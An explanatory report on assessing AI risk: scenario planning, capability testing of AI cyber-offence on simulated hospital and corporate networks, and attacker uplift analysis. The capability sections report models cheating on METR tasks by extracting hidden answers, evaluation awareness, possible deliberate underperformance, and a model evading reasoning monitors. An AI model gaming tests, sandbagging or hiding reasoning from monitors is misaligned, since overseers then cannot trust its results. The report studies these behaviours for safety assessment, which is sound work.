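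There is a technical reason not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Probabilities add up to one only if the scenarios exclude each other and cover every possibility. GO-Science's scenarios do neither, since GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several and perhaps to move from one to another. The 0.9 in the example has no clear meaning until someone defines exactly what counts as Slow Burn.

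The numbers would also be fragile. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. A planner who based probabilities on such answers could get very different results by changing the question.

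Likelihood estimates can also narrow what people prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the UK's risk register, which ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for influenza did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a set likelihood, which excludes much of what worries people about advanced AI.

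Those who favour probabilities can reply that nobody avoids them. A developer that picks C over B is behaving as if Slow Burn were not overwhelmingly likely, whether or not it writes that down. Mengesha and colleagues give all their scenarios equal weight, but admit that this is a stance of its own, because whoever chooses the scenarios decides the weights. And without likelihoods, a sufficiently terrible future can justify any precaution. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss the argument that preparing too little for AGI does more harm than preparing too much. They point out that excessive caution also does harm, such as leaving research undone, and that this harm is harder to see.

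Much of the disagreement goes away if the developer works out how likely a future would have to be to change its choice. Let p be the probability of Slow Burn, and split the remainder equally between the other two futures. The expected losses are then:

- **Option A:** 4p + 5.5(1 − p)
- **Option B:** p + 10.5(1 − p)
- **Option C:** 2p + 6.5(1 − p)

Option B has the lowest expected loss when p is above 80 per cent, A when it is below a third, and C in between. An adviser who thinks Slow Burn has a 40 per cent chance and another who says 75 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose C. The developer only has to ask whether it can defend a figure above 80 per cent. Sarma and colleagues rate specific predictions about the timing of AGI as a weak signal, though they have more confidence in trends in computing power and investment. On that evidence, so much confidence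 in a slowdown would be hard to justify. Even at 90 per cent, C's expected loss is only half a point higher than B's, and choosing C cuts the largest regret from seven to one.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for this kind of problem. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. They work out what those futures have in common, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. With a computer model, they can test a plan against thousands of futures. They ask only at the end whether the remaining failures are plausible enough to be worth preventing.

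Option C looks robust across the invented developer's three futures, so the next step is to look for a fourth in which it fails. One possibility is that criminals get around the restrictions and the trigger never fires because of the reporting gap described earlier. Option C would then become Option B without anyone deciding on the change. The developer could add an agreement with hospitals and insurers to pass on evidence from attacks, then test the option again. It can see without estimating probabilities that the agreement is a small burden compared with the failure it guards against.

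Mengesha and colleagues applied the approach to governments. They used "capabilities" to mean things a government can do in a crisis, such as containing an AI system already in use. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, they chose three features with two possible values each and looked for scenarios in all eight combinations. In the cyber scenarios, the features were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood.

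For each scenario, the team then asked whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. It also rated how much each capability would help and what harm it might do to others. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Another, which the team calls minimax, favours those that have no substitute, so that no single gap ruins the response.

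Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities that decisively stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. If the agreement among the other rules holds, governments could start work before settling how much risk to accept.

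That condition is very uncertain, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Its scenarios also resemble Take-Off more than Slow Burn, so the ranking may partly reflect the team's preference for severe futures. Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative and present them as a demonstration. The exercise does show that a small team can carry out the procedure and that others can see where the team relied on judgement.

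Their method identifies what a government should have ready but not when to use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing a plan when concrete signs appear, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks or carrying out more than half of AI research. Yet they warn against treating these signs as automatic triggers, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without dramatic policy changes, and people dispute what each one means at the time. This is a fair warning for Option C, whose triggers are meant to be binding. A single company that controls access to its model can bind itself more easily than a government can, but only if the trigger is an event that the company can observe and its managers cannot dispute.

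### How scenarios mislead

Detail makes a future feel more likely than it is, as it does in a story of a single disaster. Suppose the developer's staff write a convincing story that rests on five assumptions, each 80 per cent likely to be true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If they tend to be true together, the chance could be as high as 80 per cent, and if some make others less likely, it could be much lower than 33 per cent.

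The remedy is to ask which assumptions the decision depends on. If Option C fails whenever the first two hold, the developer should worry about a 64 per cent chance of failure, whatever happens to the other three. Although the whole story is unlikely, dismissing it for that reason would be as much of a mistake as believing it.

A handful of futures also covers few of the possibilities. Six factors on a five-point scale allow 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science describes five. Most of the others may be incoherent or differ only slightly from one another, but in the first edition eight combinations passed the consistency check and were then rejected in a vote. The developer could check whether any discarded futures like these would change its choice.

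Leaving out scenarios can bias the result. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios that the US emergency management agency used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful models with public weights exist and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it did not think these futures unlikely. That choice makes sense for a warning to governments, but for the invented developer it would make the test unfair to Option B by removing one of the futures in which B might look best.

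Using several published sets of scenarios helps less than it seems to, because some of the same people contribute to them. Kokotajlo and one of his co-authors on *AI 2027* advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used the computing power projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound. At least two experts advised both the Centre and GO-Science. Agreement between these sets that a development is plausible may therefore reflect one shared opinion. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that forecasters can make the same errors because they share social circles and incentives. They add that forecasts can influence what they predict, as Moore's law did when chip makers adopted it as a target.

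Finally, narratives about AI become outdated quickly. GO-Science's first set was more than a year old when it was published, and the office rewrote every narrative about a year later. The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025 and warned that even a month or two could change the picture substantially. The American terrorism scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s, were never revised and continued to shape planning long after the threats had changed. The underlying factors stay relevant for longer than the narratives. GO-Science kept all five of its original uncertainties, with some rearrangement, so a developer could review its factors once a year and rewrite the details whenever a major new model appears.

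### Whether it improves decisions

GO-Science says its scenarios are widely used across government, and describes one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to test its plans for health and care. It assumed AI would be highly capable, so it chose the three scenarios with the most advanced systems and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff.

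The case shows that a department can turn general scenarios into questions about its own work. Whether the department made better decisions as a result is unclear, because GO-Science describes no plan that changed and no comparison with a team that worked without scenarios. The department also skipped part of the test by assuming high capability. If the invented developer did the same, it would drop Slow Burn, the only future in its table where Option B does best, and would find B a poor choice in every remaining future.

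The influenza example is evidence that planning for one future can fail, but it doesn't show that planning for five succeeds. Sarma and colleagues claim that preparing for harder futures often produces tools useful in easier ones, but they base this on experience rather than a trial. A proper test would give similar teams the same decision, let only some use scenarios, and compare the outcomes years later.

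A developer cannot wait for such a test, but it can ask each manager to write down their preferred option, and what would change their mind, before and after each exercise. If nobody changes an option, a trigger or a safeguard over several exercises, the company is probably using scenarios to illustrate decisions it has already made.

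## Capability analysis: measuring what a system can do

The losses in the hypothetical developer's scenario table depend partly on how good its model is at breaking into other people's systems. The developer can measure this with capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. It picks the ability that a harm pathway needs, chooses a test for that ability, and sets the model up to perform as well as it can. Then it runs the test enough times to trust the result, works out what the result means, and decides when to test again. A mistake at any step can make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. Underestimates are usually more dangerous because they can lead to a careless release.

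### From a harm pathway to a test

In the hospital pathway, criminals use the model to find a flaw and then to break in. These are separate abilities, since a model might find flaws that it can't use to take control of a network. The developer learns most by testing an ability that the criminals lack and can't easily get elsewhere, because if the model lacks it too, the attack fails at that step. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this approach "bottleneck assessment".

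The guide also describes a less demanding approach called relative assessment, in which a developer compares a new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker, it probably needs no further tests. This would be a poor choice for the invented developer, whose model is unusually good in a narrow, risky field. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can perform alike on general tests while one is much better in such a field. The most demanding approach is a threat simulation, in which testers run a large part of the pathway from start to finish. It takes more resources, but it doesn't rely on experts having identified the right bottleneck.

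The developer also has to choose a type of test. The four main types differ in cost, how closely they resemble a real attack and how long they stay useful.

| Form of test | Cost | Realism | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low: software marks thousands of answers quickly | Low: it tests knowledge more than the ability to act on it | Short: scores reach the top, and answers leak into training data |
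| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous behaviour | High, and the developer pays again for each model | High, but only for what the experts think of trying | Long, because experts adapt, though results are hard to compare |
| Long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools | High to build, because people have to do the tasks too; moderate to repeat | Medium: the work is realistic but the goal is unusually clear | Until models complete the longest tasks |
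| Simulated environment, such as a copy of a company's network | Very high to build; moderate to repeat | High for the technical work, lower for the people and defenders around it | Until models solve it, sometimes within months |

Trials with human participants, which measure uplift directly, are slower and more expensive than any automated test.

A model's results can vary widely with the test and the scoring method. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how an OpenAI model performed on three sets of cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, self-contained challenges at least once. On longer scenarios that it had to carry through from planning to completion, its average success rate was 59 per cent. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".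 A developer that used only the short challenges would have thought the model much more capable than the other two sets indicate. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because "at least once" is a more generous standard than an average. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that people's difficulty ratings don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

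### Bringing out the best performance

Capability elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it, so a score always describes a model together with its set-up. The hypothetical developer would first switch off the safeguards on its test copy, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Next it would give the model the software an attacker would have and a scaffold, a program that lets the model act in many steps and see the results. It would then read the records of failed runs, fix trivial obstacles such as a tool that crashed, and try again.

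The computing budget matters as much as the tools. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, usually allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short cyber tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks under that limit. Without the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

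AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare models from different years. That is sensible for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should allow as many tokens as a serious attacker could afford. It should also plot the success rate against tokens used. If the rate is still rising at the limit, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

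No tester can anticipate every improvement users will make after release. A second team, preferably from outside, can try to beat the first team's score with its own prompts and tools. If it succeeds easily, the first team's elicitation was weak.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR works it out in three steps:

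1. It times people with the right expertise on each task. The length of a task is the average time of the attempts that succeeded, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent time horizon would be 30 minutes. The two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and the model can't be relied on for every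 shorter task.

Testing AI agents on long tasks captures a weakness that single questions miss. METR's summary *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. However, long tasks are expensive to build and to time. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and those 31 largely determine a strong model's time horizon.

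In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold.

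| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate too far beyond METR's reliable range to use |

The estimate is so sensitive because the curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, where there is little data. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of those tasks, so the interval became very wide.

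No single way of scoring cheating suits every purpose. Testers who count it as failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Finding and exploiting a bug in the test software is close to the ability the hypothetical developer wants to measure, so the developer should examine those runs separately.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but METR could not establish it with its own test.

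METR has since added much longer tasks, and published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

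The trend is more reliable than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 11.3 hours could be anything from about 5 to 26 hours.

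Critics also doubt that the horizons describe ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks and so makes AI look more capable than it is in a real workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave him some support. The company estimated that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Both rates are well below what a horizon of a working week would suggest.

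The two sets of tasks differ, and a company's estimates of its own agents' success are hard to verify. Still, the gap is too large to treat a horizon as the length of job an employer could hand over. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks than for research, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and developers can train models on goals that software can check. It is harder to check whether an attack has avoided detection, and many cyber tests leave this out.

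### The Institute's simulated attacks

AISI has built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how well Anthropic's model carried out a 32-step cyberattack. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. It completed the attack in three of ten runs, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten runs.

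A small gain in reliability at each step could account for that rise. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of steps to complete 30 per cent of its runs (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and about 98.4 per cent to complete 60 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them. Average progress is worth recording even when no run succeeds, since a model that reliably completes most of the steps may be close to completing them all.

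The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to remain unsolved for the rest of 2026. The range has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Building it took five months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according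 to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut one further run short.

These results come with qualifications. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users or cloud services, so it was unlike most companies' systems.

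For the invented developer, Zero Energy gives better evidence than The Last Ones of what a model could do to a hospital that has invested in security. Neither range tests whether the hospital's staff would notice the intruder in time. The developer could test this by adding a working security team to the simulation and recording when it first spots the attack. A model that takes over the network in every run without defenders might still fail in most runs against a team that disconnects the affected machines within an hour.

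### What a few runs can establish

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. Suppose the invented developer runs its model ten times against a simulated hospital network and it fails every time. If p is the model's true success rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

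(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that failed all ten runs could therefore still succeed up to 26 per cent of the time. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent. For a long series of failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough estimate of this limit.

A few successes leave just as much uncertainty. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The later version succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If both versions had a true rate of 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about one in four such comparisons. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version could not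 complete it, and the May version did so in three of ten runs.

Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so 50 attempts would cost about $8,400. The attempts may not be independent, though. If the same obstacle stops the model every time, repeating the attempt won't help, and 50 attempts on the same hospital would probably alert someone. A criminal group could avoid that by attacking 50 similar hospitals once each, and would break into two or three on average.

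The developer could easily miss a model like this. At a 5 per cent success rate, ten runs would produce no success about 60 per cent of the time. The developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If it can't do that many, it can run the difficult parts of the attack separately, many times each, and save the full simulation for a final check.

### How results mislead

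Running a test more times doesn't help if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems, marks a model's work with automatic checks. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which can inflate scores. Testers should have people inspect the problems that strong models keep failing, and also a sample of the passes, because bad work that a check accepts is counted as a pass.

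A test is saturated when models score too highly for it to show differences in their ability. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short cyber tests every time, so the set could not show how much more the model could do. Testers can respond with harder or newer material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on a cyber test called ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Scores on a new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one, but running an older model on both helps to connect them, as AISI did when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

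Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They might then behave better than they otherwise would, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such signs make a poor score harder to trust, though they don't prove that a model is hiding anything.

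Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer's reading of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the OpenAI model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Reading the reasoning helps only if it is an accurate record. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, so the method may be becoming less reliable as it becomes more necessary. Testers can also make a test look more like ordinary use, although a strong model may detect details that they overlooked.

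Capability tests can also mislead people who take them as a guide to everyday behaviour, because they measure what a system can do rather than what it tends to do (its propensity). AISI told Mythos Preview to attack a network, so the results show what a criminal could get the model to do. They don't show whether the model would attack another hospital's systems while a technician was using it to scan their own hospital's. To measure propensity, a developer needs separate tests that give the model realistic tasks and an opportunity to overstep, without instructing it to do so.

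GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was a sign of propensity, though it turned up in a capability test. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported other bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it means that no test result would reassure everyone. Monitoring how people and AI agents use the model inside the company adds evidence that a short test can't provide.

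### When to test again

A capability result goes out of date even if the tester did everything right. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing about 1.7-fold in six months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded even that trend. A developer that had scheduled its tests around the November estimate would have waited too long between tests.

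Events are therefore a better guide to when to retest than a fixed calendar. The invented developer should test again whenever it trains a new version, connects the model to new tools or raises the limit on how long it can work. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that an update can matter even when the model's name stays the same. The developer should also retest an unchanged model when someone publishes a better scaffold, or when falling prices let attackers afford more attempts. For Option C, it could write these events into the release plan and delay each upgrade until the new results are in.

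The invented developer should run the same tests on its strongest rivals' models, since an equally good public model would weaken Option C. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with public weights to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they tend to lag the leading models by four to six months. The centre also advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

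### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower range, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A newer version completed the range a month later.

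A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of elicitation matters. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its model can break into a typical hospital network. With weak elicitation, a capable model would have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. With strong elicitation, the chance would be 95 per cent. An incapable model never succeeds. If all ten runs fail, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is capable after all:

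- **Weak elicitation:** (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41 per cent
- **Strong elicitation:** (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5 per cent

Ten failures barely change the developer's opinion in the first case but change it a great deal in the second. One genuine success would settle the question in either case.

The developer needs to check that its elicitation was strong. It could have the same testers use the same tools on another model known to have the ability, and see how often they elicit it. It could also plant an ability in a copy of its model, train the copy to hide it, and ask a separate team to find it. Without checks like these, ten failed runs would be a weak argument for Option B, because some attackers may be better at elicitation than the developer's staff.

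## Malicious actors: who would misuse the system and what it would add

A strong test result tells the invented developer that its model could help someone break into a hospital. How much harm follows depends on who would try, what stops them now, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. A misuse assessment works through these matters in five steps:

1. Describe the people who might misuse the system: their skill, resources and aims.
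2. Find the steps in the harm pathway that stop them today.
3. Work out which of those steps the system makes easier, and by how much.
4. Subtract the help that safeguards would prevent.
5. Ask what the same people would use if they couldn't use this system.

The remaining help is the system's own contribution to the harm. These steps assume that somebody intends the harm, so they don't cover AI agents that do damage without a malicious user.

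### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorted cyber operations into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Kind of operation | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic, with moderate effort or no particular target | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
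| OC3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | Rare, top-priority operations | The most capable states |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe individual operations, so a capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks at random. RAND designed the scale to help AI companies protect their models from theft, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also applies five levels of attacker to the theft of research secrets. Murray and colleagues use the classes to model misuse, which requires more care because an amateur who could never steal a model may still be able to open an account and use it.

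The scale also leaves out attackers' aims, which the developer has to add. A ransomware gang wants a hospital that can pay. A spy wants to read patient records unnoticed and has no reason to shut anything down. The developer can't expect a lack of profit to deter someone who wants disruption for its own sake.

Murray and colleagues get 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They shorten the list by removing unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and by favouring attacks that have happened before, though they keep a few new ones for variety. The invented developer might settle on an OC2 criminal who demands a ransom from a small hospital, an OC3 syndicate that attacks the scheduling company serving forty hospitals, and an OC4 group that steals records.

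AI is making the classes of attacker harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from the rest. The developer should therefore class attackers by what they can do without its model, because otherwise it will count part of the model's help as skill they already had.

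### What stops them today

The developer's capability tests concentrated on abilities that attackers lack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind estimated the cost of the steps that hold attackers back. They asked ten of Google's security specialists what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks without AI, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. For each phase, the specialists estimated how many days a typical expert at Google would need and what else the attacker would have to buy. The team converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

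Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36 per cent of the resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 per cent. Breaking in took only about 10 per cent.

These shares limit how much money a model can save an attacker. If it cuts the cost of preparing tools by three-quarters, the whole attack becomes 27 per cent cheaper. If it eliminates the cost of a phase that takes 3 per cent of the resources, the attacker saves 3 per cent. The number of attacks can change much more than the cost does, because criminals compare cost with expected gain. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack on a small hospital costs $100,000 and brings in $80,000 on average. Gangs that know this won't attempt it. If a model cuts the cost by 27 per cent, to $73,000, the same attack makes a profit on average, and every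 gang that can raise the money has a reason to try.

The estimates are rough because only one or two specialists costed each case. The thirteen attacks were also far more damaging than the ordinary crime that a small hospital faces. RAND points out that for a state that already has tools and infrastructure, one more attack costs much less than building everything from scratch. A model that makes tools cheap may therefore help a new gang more than it helps an established agency.

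A cheap step can also stop most attackers if it usually fails. Murray and colleagues therefore weight each step's likelihood of success more heavily than its cost, and the nine cyber risk models that accompany their method are built this way. The hypothetical developer could mark a step as a bottleneck if it is expensive or likely to fail.

### Three kinds of help

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help an attacker:

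- **Greater skill:** people can carry out attacks that were beyond them.
- **Greater volume:** people who could already attack do so faster and against more targets.
- **New attacks:** autonomous systems make possible attacks that nobody could carry out before.

In the invented case, an amateur with greater skill might break into a hospital network for the first time. A syndicate with greater volume might attack fifty hospitals in the time it used to take to attack five. A new kind of attack might hit every hospital in a region within the same hour and adjust to each one's response faster than any human team could.

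A model could help attackers succeed more often or attack more often, and these effects change the number of break-ins by different amounts and need different tests. If 20 criminal groups each attack five hospitals a year and succeed one time in ten, there are 10 break-ins a year (all figures are invented). If the model raises their success rate to 15 per cent, there are 15. If it leaves the success rate alone but doubles the number of attacks, there are 20. A trial that gives people one task, with or without the model, could detect the first change but would miss the second. To estimate the increase in attacks, the developer needs to know how many attacks one person can supervise and what each costs.

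In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly offered attackers speed and scale. They based this partly on a model that solved 11 of 50 challenges, and that result is a poor guide to models that take over entire simulated networks.

### Measuring uplift with human participants

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard way to run one. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it:

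U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 2 means it doubles performance. The people without AI must still have search engines and other ordinary tools, or the comparison will overstate what the model adds. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI works alone. This would be especially useful to the invented developer, because if the model does as well alone as it does with a skilled user, attackers' lack of skill no longer protects the hospital.

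If people without AI never succeed, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of actor dangerous. In a small study, people without AI may have failed by chance, so the developer should run more attempts before drawing that conclusion.

As with marginal risk, the absolute change matters too. A model that raises success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent has a U of 5 but adds only four successes per thousand attempts, while a model that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent has a U of 1.5 and adds 200.

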